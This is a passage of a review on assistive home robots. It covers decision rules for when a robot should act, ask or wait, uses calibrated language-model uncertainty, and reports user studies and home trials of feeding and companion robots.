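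The best reply starts from Armstrong and Mindermann's own observation that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A robot could use the same assumptions, and a language model may already have picked up many of them from text. But the assumptions won't be the same everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

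A robot also doesn't need a complete and permanent ranking, only answers that are stable enough for the decision at hand. Ana will want a full mug kept upright however the robot phrases the question, so a weight describes that preference well. Her answer about how often the robot should check on her may be less stable. The robot could ask on two days, starting from an interval of ten minutes on one and two hours on the other. If her answers agree, the preference is worth storing. If they differ, the robot should tell her so and let her think it over, because averaging them would give a precise number for a preference she hasn't formed.

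## When the robot should act, ask or wait

Asking before rearranging Ana's pill boxes looked best, but in that example the question was no burden to her. If the robot assigns a value to the burden of a question, it can compare asking with acting on its guess and with waiting.

Let p be the probability that the robot has correctly guessed what Ana wants. Suppose correct help gains her 10 points, a mistake loses her 15, and a question loses her 2. She always answers truthfully, and if she says no, the robot does nothing.

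- Acting is worth 10p − 15(1 − p), or 25p − 15.
- Asking is worth 10p − 2.
- Waiting is worth 0.

The robot should therefore wait if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and about 0.87, and act if p is higher. The table also shows what happens if the penalty for a mistake is 200, as it might be with medicine.

| p | Ask | Act, mistake costs 15 | Best choice | Act, mistake costs 200 | Best choice |
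|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | −12.5 | Wait | −179 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 3 | −2.5 | Ask | −95 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 6 | 5 | Ask | −32 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 8.75 | Act | −0.5 | Ask |

Acting is better than asking when the expected loss from a mistake, 15 × (1 − p), is smaller than the loss from asking. The benefit of 10 doesn't affect this choice, because Ana gets it either way if the guess is right. With medicine, acting is better only if p is above 0.99.

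The calculation leaves out several things. Ana may not mind one question but resent the tenth, and her tea gets cold while the robot waits for an answer. The robot's p may be wrong, and so may Ana's answer, for example if she says yes to be polite. If she agreed to 10% of wrong guesses, asking at p = 0.5 would still be worth 2.25 when the risk is an ordinary mistake, but −7 when it is a mistake with medicine.

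Waiting can also have an expected value above 0, because the robot may learn something without asking. Suppose p is 0.5, and Ana's next movement will raise it to 0.95 or lower it to 0.05, with equal probability. If the robot waits for that movement and acts only if p rises, the expected value is about 4.4, compared with 3 for asking now. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces that value by less than 1.4. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes this value of waiting in a general model of when software should take the initiative. In the model, permission is separate from the estimates. A system must have a verified record of what the user has authorised, and can't infer permission from behaviour. A robot that was 99.5% sure Ana would want her son to know about a missed pill would still need her consent to tell him.

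### Turning a model's scores into a rule for asking

Many recent robots use a language model to plan, and the probabilities it gives its options may not match how often they are right. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past performance to decide how many options to keep. For example, the paper's system, KnowNo, is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The language model proposes four next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability.

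To see how the method works, suppose the robot has a record of 19 mornings on which Ana said what she wanted. For each morning, it calculates a score:

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right answer

It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the designer wants the right answer to be among the remaining options at least 85% of the time, the robot takes the score in position (19 + 1) × 0.85, which is the 17th. If that score is 0.7, the robot from then on keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If today's probabilities are 0.62 for tea, 0.33 for soup and 0.05 for cereal, it keeps tea and soup and asks which she wants. If tea has 0.80 and soup 0.15, it keeps only tea and makes it.

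If today is like the earlier mornings, today's score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions among them. It therefore has at least a 17 in 20 chance of being 0.7 or lower, which would put the right answer among the robot's options. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a worse model has higher scores on the past mornings, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. In a test based on an office kitchen, KnowNo found the right plan in 87% of scenarios whether it used Google's PaLM 2 or the weaker GPT-3.5. It asked for help in 67% of scenarios with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

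For chores with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each past chore by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the whole chore. In 50 trials, a real robot arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of the trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it needed help at least once in 92%.

The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, including those where the robot asks. In the kitchen test with PaLM 2, the robot acted without asking in 33 of every 100 scenarios, and the plan was wrong in 13 of every 100. In the worst case, all 13 were among the 33, and the robot was right only 61% of the time when it acted without asking. The guarantee allows this, although the calculation above requires p to be about 0.87 each time the robot acts. The robot could also make frequent mistakes with pills and still meet the guarantee if it did well enough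 with mugs.

Ren and colleagues used 400 past examples for calibration. A 99% target needs at least 99. The examples have to resemble the situations the robot will face, so Ana's examples would soon be out of date if her habits changed. The guarantee also assumes that people answer truthfully, that the text description of the scene is complete, and that the robot can carry out its plan. The robots in the sorting and kitchen tests were real, but the researchers simulated the person's preferences for the sorting task and assumed that all help was accurate. KnowNo never has to decide whether help is wanted, because it starts from an instruction. A proactive version would need "do nothing" as an option.

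### When the robot can't do what the person wants

Asking Ana which mug she wants is no use if the robot can't grip either of them. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, some later methods separate ambiguous requests from difficult tasks. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, build this distinction into the rule. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then gives a probability to each result and to "none of the above", and conformal prediction decides which to keep:

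- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If more than one option remains, it asks what the person meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls, and learns from the correction.

The researchers tested the system in simulation and on a real arm, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions for each task. When the arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, an earlier method that followed the model's choice raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. Calibrated questions added another 15 points for the ambiguous instructions. People also had to step in less than with two methods that didn't use questions, although the comparison counted a whole question and answer as no more human effort than a single step of steering the arm.

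### Using a model's stated confidence as p

A simpler approach is to prompt the language model for a confidence estimate and use it as p. *Uncertainty in Action* (2025) has agents express their uncertainty in words, then tries to improve the estimates by having them reinterpret the scene, sample several actions and reason about hypothetical cases.

Having models state their own confidence has worked poorly for robots. Ren and colleagues had a model label itself "certain" or "uncertain", and found that this gave the user no control over the success rate. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy had a model state a probability for each option. When the model answered directly, it was often overconfident, or the final set left out the right option too often. When it reasoned step by step first, it often overestimated ambiguity, and in some tests the robot asked a question nearly every time. Conformal prediction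 can make up for poor probabilities by keeping more options, but then the robot asks so often that the questions are of little use.

Overconfidence is especially harmful when mistakes are serious. Suppose a model's confidence is 99.5% but it is right only 70% of the time. The robot would act in both of the earlier cases. The true expected value of acting is 2.5 when the possible mistake is ordinary and −53 when it involves medicine, compared with 5 for asking in either case.

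Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy got better probabilities by having the model work in two stages. It first lists what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then estimates how well each movement fits each meaning. Suppose someone says to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movement options put it in the right-hand hole. The model gives that hole a high probability when asked directly, but in two stages it also allows for the person being left-handed, and so assigns some probability to "none of the above". The two-stage method gave the best balance between keeping the right option and limiting questions. The tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash to evaluate the options, and newer models may make different errors, so a robot would need recalibrating whenever its model changed.

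### Choosing a useful question

A robot that learns routines may be unsure about dozens of objects at once. SLaTe-PRO, the program that predicts what a resident will move in the next half hour, can ask about an activity, such as "will you be having dinner soon?", or about an object, such as whether she will have cereal today. For each possible question, it calculates

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

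The robot ignores objects whose predictions it is more than 90% sure of. If the best remaining question has an expected gain above 0.5, the robot asks it and revises the forecast to fit the answer. Patel and colleagues allowed one question per prediction.

The program asked a question for about 18% of its predictions, and its F1 score rose from 0.57 to 0.60. For the 30% of object movements that belonged to the least regular activities, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.49, or to 0.46 when it could ask only one of the two kinds of question. A perfect source supplied all the answers, so the results don't show how people would respond to being asked.

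Patel and colleagues don't explain why the gain was so small, but their figures suggest some reasons. The program asked nothing for 82% of its predictions, so those predictions didn't change. The largest improvement was in less than a third of the movements. Also, one answer rarely removes all the uncertainty. If Ana says she is about to have breakfast, the robot still has to guess between cereal and oatmeal. If she says she won't have cereal, the program may switch to oatmeal even if she isn't having breakfast, a mistake that Patel and colleagues observed.

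More questions might have helped, but 18% is already a lot, about 17 questions over a 16-hour day if the robot makes a prediction every ten minutes. The rule also ignores what is at stake, because it measures only uncertainty. A robot that is 95% sure which pills Ana needs has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty left, so no question could pass the threshold of 0.5. But if a mistake counts as −200, asking is worth 7.5 and acting is worth −0.5. A question would pass easily if the robot had no idea which of two equally good mugs to choose.

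He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, look at whether a robot that asks more also helps more. They used the simulated households from COOPERA, in which a robot sees the first part of what someone is doing and has to infer the rest. Their robot can ask about the person's intention, about the specific task, or about both. To compare different versions, they divide accuracy by the number of questions:

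clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that is right 80% of the time and asks one question every five steps scores 0.67, while one that is right 90% of the time but asks four questions every five steps scores 0.50.

Models generally inferred intentions and tasks better when they could ask questions. But a model that had seen a few examples of when to ask got high accuracy mainly by asking the most, and one without examples asked often with little benefit. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each question, was about as accurate but asked fewer questions. All the people were simulated, so the results don't show whether the questions would annoy real users. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats questions about someone's general intention and questions about a single task as equally burdensome.

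### Choosing the moment to interrupt

How much a robot's question disrupts someone depends on when the robot asks it. Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, describe two earlier experiments. In one, people worked more slowly, made more errors and felt more anxious when interrupted in the middle of a computer task than when interrupted at natural breaks. In the other, a robot asked its human teammates questions, and the timing, the content and how close the robot stood all affected how well people worked. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) also cites research on how long people take to recover from a badly timed interruption.

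*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a method that spaces out a robot's questions over time. The threshold for asking is high just after a question, then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum for that number of goals, is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold falls from 90% to 30% over ten minutes. Before Ana reached for the mug, the robot's beliefs were 0.5 for tea, 0.3 for cereal and 0.2 for soup. Its uncertainty was 94% of the maximum, so it could ask immediately. After the reach, its uncertainty is about 53%, so it would have to wait about six minutes after its last question.

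In 967 simulated cooking sessions, BALI identified the right recipe 57.5% of the time without asking questions and 75% to 79% of the time when it asked them, depending on the language model. It asked about two questions per session. On a real robot, it took 12 to 14 seconds to decide each step. The only people who tried it were members of the research group, in three demonstrations.

A clock can stop the robot from nagging Ana, but it can't detect whether she is on the phone. Tang and colleagues treat interruptibility as a hidden state that a system must estimate, along with the person's goals. In the earlier calculation, suppose a question carries a penalty of 2 if Ana is free and 8 if she is busy, and the robot thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she is busy. The expected penalty is 3.8, so the robot should ask only if p is between 0.38 and about 0.75. At p = 0.8, it would now act without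 asking. If it knew that she was busy, it would never ask, and would act on any guess with p above 0.6. A robot that only tries to avoid interrupting will therefore take more risks when Ana is busy, unless it can save the question for later. One natural time to ask is just after she puts something down, which is when Liu and colleagues' tabletop robot decided what to do.

Someone who is busy may also need the interruption more. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that learned in simulation when to alert its supervisor, based partly on how much intervention was likely to help. In a study with a real robot, participants supervised it while they sorted objects into categories, and struggled to divide their attention. They found the alerts most useful when they were busy with the sorting, because the alerts reminded them to check on the robot. But they were responsible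 for the robot, whereas Ana might not want to hear about a robot's problems while she is on the phone.

### Making mistakes cheaper

If Ana can easily undo a mistake, the robot has less reason to ask. Suppose a quick way to correct mistakes lowers the penalty for a mistake from 15 to 4. Acting is then better than asking when p is above 0.5, instead of above 0.87.

Terashima and colleagues tested this in a mock restaurant, where people playing customers could press a button on a tablet to tell a serving robot that something had gone wrong. A language model then worked out the problem from the order and the robot's actions so far, so participants didn't have to describe it. The robot completed 21 of 38 orders (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it, but only eight of those 43 successes came from pressing the button. Without those eight, the success rate with the button would have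 been 70%, so about half of the improvement had some other cause, perhaps chance or differences between the two groups of participants.

Average anxiety ratings were also lower in the group with the button, at 2.2 out of 5 compared with 3.1. Terashima and colleagues think just having a way to correct the robot reassured people, since few of them used it. But that group saw fewer failures, which could explain the difference. Some participants never pressed the button because they didn't notice the robot's mistakes, even though they were watching it closely. Ana would probably miss more, because the robot is supposed to work while she does something else.

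## Whether people want help they did not ask for

Suppose the robot guesses correctly that Ana wants tea and fills the kettle before she reaches it. That would be a success under the calculation for whether to act, ask or wait, but Ana might still mind that a machine started something in her kitchen without asking her. Researchers have looked for reactions like this by varying how much initiative a robot takes and who controls it.

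### When the robot speaks up first

Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu had 24 volunteers carry an object towards a robot about 5 metres away, past obstacles that left at least four possible routes. The reactive version of the robot moved towards the volunteer's hand. The anticipatory version moved towards the place where a program predicted the hand would be 2.5 seconds later. The proactive version did the same, and if the volunteer took a needlessly long route, it mentioned a shorter one and asked which they preferred.

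Volunteers rated the robot higher on several seven-point scales when it used predictions. Anticipation most improved ratings of comfort and of the robot's contribution to a fluent handover, while the spoken suggestion most improved ratings of its contribution to performance. Volunteers found the task easier when the robot adapted to them without talking. Equal numbers chose the anticipatory and proactive versions as the best overall.

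One volunteer said approvingly that being asked "takes responsibility away from me", but Ana may not want to give up responsibility for her breakfast. Little was at stake in the study, since the volunteers came from the research institute and a partner university and stopped before handing anything over.

In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) gave a robot many more chances to interrupt. Pairs of people had 45 minutes to solve four puzzles in an escape room, with the help of a child-sized humanoid robot that ran on a language model. For 14 pairs, the robot relayed hints but otherwise spoke only when someone used its name. For the other 14, it responded to everything anyone said, and after 90 seconds without interaction it asked how they were getting on and whether it could help.

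The proactive robot had about 98 exchanges per session, compared with 29 for the reactive one. Ten of the 14 pairs with the proactive robot solved the whole room, compared with 13 of 14 with the reactive one, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, people's ratings of the two robots did not differ significantly on any measure. Differences appeared only when the researchers divided participants by experience and personality. These are the average ratings by experience with robots, where the three measures use different questions and can't be compared with one another:

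| Participants | Measure | Reactive robot | Proactive robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 with robot experience | Intelligence | 3.70 | 2.95 |
| 20 without | Competence | 5.19 | 7.67 |
| 20 without | Discomfort | 3.44 | 2.59 |

The intelligence questionnaire measures how responsible and sensible the robot seems, while the competence questionnaire measures how responsive and reliable it seems. The two groups therefore didn't simply give opposite answers to the same question. Introverts and people new to escape rooms also found the proactive robot more competent, while extroverts found the reactive one more intelligent and more likeable.

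Vitry and colleagues suggest that people want a robot to supply what they lack, so they like one that takes the lead when they feel unsure and prefer one that waits when they feel confident. If so, in her own kitchen Ana would want the robot to wait, but her visiting sister, who doesn't know where anything is, might be glad if it spoke up.

The evidence for this is weak. If the researchers compared all eight ratings and four puzzle times in each of the eight subgroups, they made 96 comparisons, and about five would be significant by chance. They report 18, which suggests that some of the effects are real but doesn't show which ones. Some subgroups were also very small; only eight people without robot experience met the proactive robot. And the two members of each pair shared one robot and one conversation, so their ratings were not independent.

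### Who controls the robot

A person's sense of agency is their feeling of being in control of their actions and the consequences. Researchers measure it directly with a questionnaire or indirectly, for instance by asking people how much time seemed to pass between an action and its effect. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire in *Preserving Sense of Agency* and cite doubts about how well the indirect measures predict people's experience. They also cite research linking a stronger sense of control to better health in older adults.

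Their participants were 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university. They watched a 90-second video of a household robot, read descriptions of four ways it could work, and imagined using each. Six questions, covering things such as control, predictability and responsibility, gave each version an agency score from 1 to 5. A statistical model then separated the effect of the robot acting autonomously from the effect of a third party, meaning a manufacturer that programs the robot or an operator who steers it remotely:

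agency = 3.365 − 0.865 × A − 1.996 × T + 0.980 × A × T

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if somebody steers it. T is 1 if a third party is involved and 0 if not.

| Version of the robot | A | T | Predicted agency | Loss compared with steering it oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it | 0 | 0 | 3.37 | – |
| The user programs it and it acts autonomously | 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.87 |
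| The manufacturer programs it and it acts autonomously | 1 | 1 | 1.48 | 1.88 |
| A remote operator steers it | 0 | 1 | 1.37 | 2.00 |

Autonomy lowers ratings by 0.87 points when the user has programmed the robot. When a third party is involved, autonomy makes almost no difference (−0.865 + 0.980 is about 0.1), and participants' ratings of the two third-party versions did not differ significantly. For participants who said they trusted the third party, the model adds 1.25 points, which raises the predicted rating for the remote operator to 2.62, about the same as for the robot the user programs. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can still feel in control of a robot that acts autonomously if they program it themselves.

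The descriptions that participants read differed in more than who programmed the robot. The user-programmed robot came with a controller for taking over if the user was unhappy with it, and the manufacturer's autonomous robot did not. The manufacturer's robot was also the only one that could start chores without a command. The gap of about one point between these two robots could therefore come from who wrote the program, the chance to take over, or the unasked help. The cause matters for Ana because adding a way to take over is much easier than having her program the robot.

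Participants also ranked the four versions for particular tasks. They liked the two autonomous versions best for watering plants and fetching the mail. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother while the user is away, they most often ranked steering the robot themselves first, and some then preferred a remote operator to any program because they wanted a human involved. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching the user's medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. They generally wanted to be more involved in riskier tasks, and when the helper was a robot rather than a person.

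People who only imagine steering a robot don't get tired doing it, but some participants ranked the version they would steer lower because they doubted they could control it well. That is a much bigger concern for Marek, who uses a chin joystick. In *Cyber Human Interaction*, a review of wheelchair-mounted arms, Rupp and Behal (2022) add that the layered menus on some arms may frustrate people whose memory or thinking is also impaired.

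Studies of people using robots suggest that control and convenience do conflict. According to Yang and colleagues, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* found that when people used a robot to grasp objects, more robot autonomy improved performance but reduced their sense of agency. This fits the higher satisfaction with manual control in the spinal cord injury study that Goldau and colleagues cite. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) studied the preferences of people with mobility impairments who use feeding robots. According to Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, it established that these users do not uniformly want more robot autonomy, and that their preferences depend on comfort, predictability and how well the robot's behaviour fits the situation.

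### Control without commands

Marek might feel in control of a robot without giving it orders. Gupta and colleagues use the term "implicit control" for when a robot acts autonomously but adjusts to cues the person gives naturally, such as chewing or turning away. They base their case on two feeding robots.

In *WAFFLE*, Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) built a system that decides when a feeding robot should offer the next bite. A motion sensor on the user's glasses and a microphone against the throat pick up head movements, chewing and talking. Twice a second, a neural network uses the latest second of signals to estimate how long it will be until the next bite. The spoon moves towards the mouth when the estimate is at or below a threshold, normally 6 seconds, and stops when it is above. For example, the estimate might be 9 seconds while the user is chewing, so the spoon would stay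 still. When the user swallows, the estimate might drop to 4 seconds and the spoon would start moving. If the user then began to speak, the estimate might rise above 6 seconds and the spoon would stop partway.

The network's estimates are rough. On people it had not learned from, it was wrong by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average time. The system probably works more by reconsidering twice a second and stopping when the person is busy than by predicting the right moment.

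Padmanabha and colleagues compared it with two other methods. In one, the robot brought food every 45 seconds. In the other, the robot asked people to open their mouths when they were ready, waited until a camera detected an open mouth, and then completed the whole movement. Fifteen people without impairments, aged 19 to 28, sat strapped into a wheelchair. With each method, they took three bites while eating alone and three while talking to a researcher.

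When they ate alone, 13 of the 15 said the wearable sensors got the timing right, compared with 9 for the open mouth and none for the fixed schedule. Conversation made timing harder, and only 8 said the sensors got it right, the same number as for the schedule. These are the average ratings out of 7 for eating in company, calculated from the individual scores that the researchers published:

| Statement | Every 45 seconds | Open mouth | Wearable sensors |
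|---|---|---|---|
| I felt in control of the robot | 3.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| It required no mental workload | 5.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| It allowed natural conversation | 5.0 | 3.4 | 5.9 |

With the sensors, people felt as much in control as when they gave an explicit signal, and they needed no more mental effort than with the fixed schedule. Thirteen of the 15 ranked the sensors first overall. The comparison somewhat favored the sensors, though. Several participants complained that the camera often missed an open mouth, so some of the effort came from a poor detector, and a 45-second wait is long for anyone eating alone.

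Participants' comments were also less favourable than the averages. Seven of the 15 said they felt most in control when they opened their mouths for a bite, because that was a clear signal. One of them pointed out that the only way to refuse a bite with the sensors was to talk, chew or pretend to chew. Two participants preferred the fixed schedule. One speaks slowly and pauses to think, and the robot treated the pauses as cues to feed, "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk". The other wanted to eat while talking, but the robot held back whenever it detected speech, so this participant had to stay "unnaturally still" to be fed. Both had ordinary habits that differed from the pattern the network had learned.

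Two people with motor impairments, a 47-year-old man with a spinal cord injury and a 48-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis, then tried the sensors at home with a different robot arm, for six bites alone and six in company. When allowed to adjust how readily the robot approached, they chose opposite ends of the scale. Both gave the highest possible rating for control when eating alone, and the man said, "I'm in control of the meal." The woman preferred the robot to carers who watch television while feeding her, although it once failed to stop when she moved her head. Their experience is better evidence than the students' of what would suit Marek, but there were only two of them. They also didn't compare the sensors with another method in these sessions, though both had used a version with explicit signals in an earlier study.

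The second system, CRAFTT, responds to discomfort. According to Gupta and colleagues, a camera records small facial expressions, head movements and gaze, and the program compares them with the person's usual state. It adjusts how fast the arm approaches and how far from the mouth it stops, weighing comfort against speed and physical effort. Twenty-six people without impairments tried both CRAFTT and a version that didn't adapt, and they didn't know which was which.

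Many noticed the difference anyway, and one said the robot "seems to understand me". People who liked the adaptive version often liked it for opposite reasons. It moved faster for one participant and slower for another, and some liked that it came closer while others liked that it stopped further away, so no single fixed setting could have satisfied them all. Some participants preferred the version that didn't adapt because it was more consistent.

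Gupta and colleagues sorted the comments from both studies by theme. In 11 of 15 relevant comments about the wearable sensors and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT, people described feeling in control because the robot responded to them. A single researcher coded each set of comments, and the team includes people who built the two systems. CRAFTT's participants were asked only which robot they would keep using and why, so the theme of control is partly the researchers' interpretation.

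People can also feel more in control than they are. One CRAFTT participant said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions", but the program adjusts speed and distance, and Gupta and colleagues do not describe a facial expression that reliably stops the arm. If Marek wrongly believed he could stop a fork by wincing, his confidence would put him at risk. Gupta and colleagues suggest that designers could combine implicit control with an explicit safety override.

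### Asking before moving

In both feeding studies, people had already agreed to a meal, and the robot only decided when or how to deliver each bite. Ana's robot would also decide whether to start helping. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, discussed this with four people in their 70s and 80s. They first asked the participants about difficulties at home, then showed them videos of a cabinet that opens and closes its own drawers and a cart that carries things between rooms.

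All four participants wanted the cart to come to them by itself when both their hands were full. All four thought medication reminders would be useful, and two wanted the medicine drawer to open at the right time. In other situations, they generally wanted the robot to wait for a request. One was happy for the cart to serve as a seat for putting on shoes, but only when asked. Participants often wanted the robot to ask for confirmation before closing a drawer or moving. They wanted to know beforehand where it was going, and one asked for adjustable drawers that wouldn't startle people.

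They wanted unprompted help with medicine, while the students wanted to steer the robot themselves when it fetched medication. The tasks may explain the difference, since a person whose drawer is opened still picks out the pills, while a robot that fetches them could bring the wrong ones. Ana might welcome a robot that opens her pill drawer at eight and says why, but object to one that arrives with the pills already counted out. The two groups also differed in age, and probably in how often they forget a dose. Rupp and Behal describe research in which older adults wanted robots for jobs such as cleaning and lawn care but preferred a human to help with cooking, so whether the helper is a robot or a person can matter as much as whether the help was requested.

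People may also expect more initiative from a robot than they say they want. For *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture*, Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 20 designers and architects about a shape-changing robotic wall, then had 12 people do tasks with the wall while a hidden operator controlled it. People wanted to be in control, but they also expected the wall to take account of things they had never told it.

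Researchers can't learn from four older people's reactions to videos how it would feel to be asked for confirmation about a drawer for the twentieth time in a day. The feeding robot that waited for an open mouth was in effect asking for confirmation before every bite, and after only three bites in company, people found it more demanding than the version timed by sensors. But they nearly always wanted the bite, and a badly timed spoonful did little harm, whereas a closing drawer could trap Ana's fingers.

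## What trials in homes and care settings have shown

In most of the studies described so far, people met a robot for an hour or two in a laboratory, or a program simulated the person. A home is a harder setting for a robot. The light in Ana's kitchen changes during the morning, her sister leaves bags on the floor, and no engineer is there to restart the program when it freezes. Ana may also lose interest after a few weeks. Trials in homes can reveal such problems, but researchers have mostly used them to test whether a robot works and whether people will use it. Those tests have to come before any test of how well the robot understands people.

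### Social robots in older people's homes

Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, reviewed 39 studies of robots that people used in their own homes or in supported flats. Most of these robots talk or look somewhat like a person or an animal, and they offer help such as reminders, company, mental exercises and health coaching. Older adults were the main users in 37 of the studies. The studies had between 1 and 220 participants, and the robots stayed for between two days and four years.

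Poor performance was the most common barrier, reported in 23 studies. Robots broke down, misheard speech, lost their connection or had trouble getting around, and people then trusted them less and found them less useful. In 20 studies, the robot didn't match what people expected. The household's schedule was a barrier in 11 studies, and the size or layout of the home in eight.

Hobbit, a mobile robot, stayed with older people in Austria, Greece and Sweden. In the review of 39 studies by Karaosmanoglu and colleagues, it was the only robot that researchers had fully designed with its intended users, who worked with pictures and prototypes in two workshops. Residents found it easier to use Hobbit when they felt safe with it and had encouragement from family and friends. Poor performance, the robot's size, objects in the home and a lack of control over the robot made it harder. Only one other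 study in the review reported lack of control as a barrier. In 36 of the studies, people used the robot partly because they found it useful, but this did not come up in Hobbit's. Designing a robot with its users evidently doesn't guarantee that it will work reliably in their homes, and it is hard to judge how people feel about a robot's initiative if the robot keeps failing.

Companion robots have an easier job, since many are small and soft and don't have to carry anything. In the longest study in the review, people lived with Hyodol, a companion robot with a human-like appearance, for up to four years. Everyone interviewed felt less lonely or less bored because the robot made them talk. Eight of them seemed to have no contact with their families. The study relied on interviews, so it is better evidence of what people liked about the robot than of how much it reduced their loneliness.

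More often, people lost interest once they knew what a robot could do. In four studies, surprising behaviour helped to hold their attention, sometimes after they triggered it by accident. Surprises may suit a toy animal, but Marek would not want them from a robot arm that is feeding him.

Some of the robots helped without being asked at the time. One of them, Tessa, looks like a flowerpot with a face and speaks reminders and messages to help people through the day. This help needs little more than a clock, but in one of the two studies of Tessa, the robot reduced the burden on caregivers in some ways and added to it in others.

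The review gives some support to robots that adapt. In seven studies, a robot's ability to learn and adapt encouraged people to use it, and in five, a lack of customization discouraged them. These figures only count how many studies reported each theme. Measuring what adaptation adds would require comparing the same robot with and without it. Only five of the 39 studies were randomized trials, and in four of those it was unclear whether the people assessing the results knew who had used the robot. In seven of the 39, caregivers or researchers encouraged or told people to use the robot, so frequent use didn't always mean they liked it.

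### A feeding robot in the laboratory and at home

Trials of robots that feed people have been much shorter, but they show more clearly which decisions the robot makes. Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019), in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, used a PR2, a large mobile robot with two arms, to put food into people's mouths. The robot holds a bowl in one hand and a spoon or fork in the other. The user decides when it scoops food, wipes the spoon or delivers the bite, and clicks a button to start each action. The robot works out how to move, using one camera to find the highest point of the food in the bowl and another to find the user's mouth.

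Eight people with impairments that made it hard to feed themselves tried the feeding robot in a laboratory, in sessions of about two hours. The robot fed them successfully in 99 of 100 attempts, and the one failure occurred when somebody accidentally pressed the stop button. On average, participants rated the robot 4.75 out of 5 for comfort, compared with 2.88 for their usual way of eating, and 4.5 for independence, compared with 3.25.

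The conditions were favourable. Participants ate only yogurt and mixed fruit, and the experimenters refilled the bowl after every five bites. Because someone was always standing by with a stop button, the researchers had also reduced the sensitivity of the program that detects dangerous or abnormal events, to avoid false alarms. When the paper's first author ate with the robot on 22 days, using a wider range of foods and utensils, the robot failed in 16 of 444 attempts (3.6%). The causes included camera faults, collisions, false alarms and a frozen program. At that rate, a person would have about one failure in a 30-bite meal.

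Researchers also tested the PR2 for three days in February 2017 at the California home of Henry Evans, who has been quadriplegic and unable to speak since a stroke in 2003. Using a head tracker and a one-button mouse, he fed himself yogurt more than 130 times over six sessions, in morning, evening and night-time light, and succeeded every time. Each spoonful took about 78 seconds, roughly twice as long as for participants in the laboratory, probably because he pointed with his head and usually had the robot wipe the spoon. The trial showed that he could operate the robot himself, though an experimenter was there to stop it if necessary. Evans had worked with the researchers since 2010, so his success is weaker evidence of how someone like Marek would manage in his first three days.

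### Ten meals in one home

Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, built a system for whole meals of ordinary food. Its arm fits on a wheelchair or a hospital table. They put the cost at about $50,000, compared with $400,000 for the PR2 system. The user sees the plate on a phone or tablet and taps a piece of food. An image-recognition program suggests three possible outlines of the piece, and the user picks one. The robot then chooses from seven ways of moving the fork, and learns from experience which one suits each food. By default, it waits for the user's approval between stages, but users can let it continue by itself, for example when its camera detects food on the fork.

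The University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) describes two trials of the system, both in 2024. In the first, six people with motor impairments each ate a meal in an office, a conference room or a campus cafeteria. The fork picked up the food in 137 of 182 attempts, or 75%. A typical bite took between one minute and nearly two and a half, depending on the person, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Users solved 47 problems themselves, such as missed bites and mistaken taps, and researchers stepped in 24 times, about once every six bites. Nearly half of the 47 came from one man, whose phone kept showing full-screen pop-ups. Participants still rated their control and independence higher with the robot than with a caregiver. Their ratings of how easy the system was to use ranged from an F, given by a man who could already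 feed himself by another method, to an A+.

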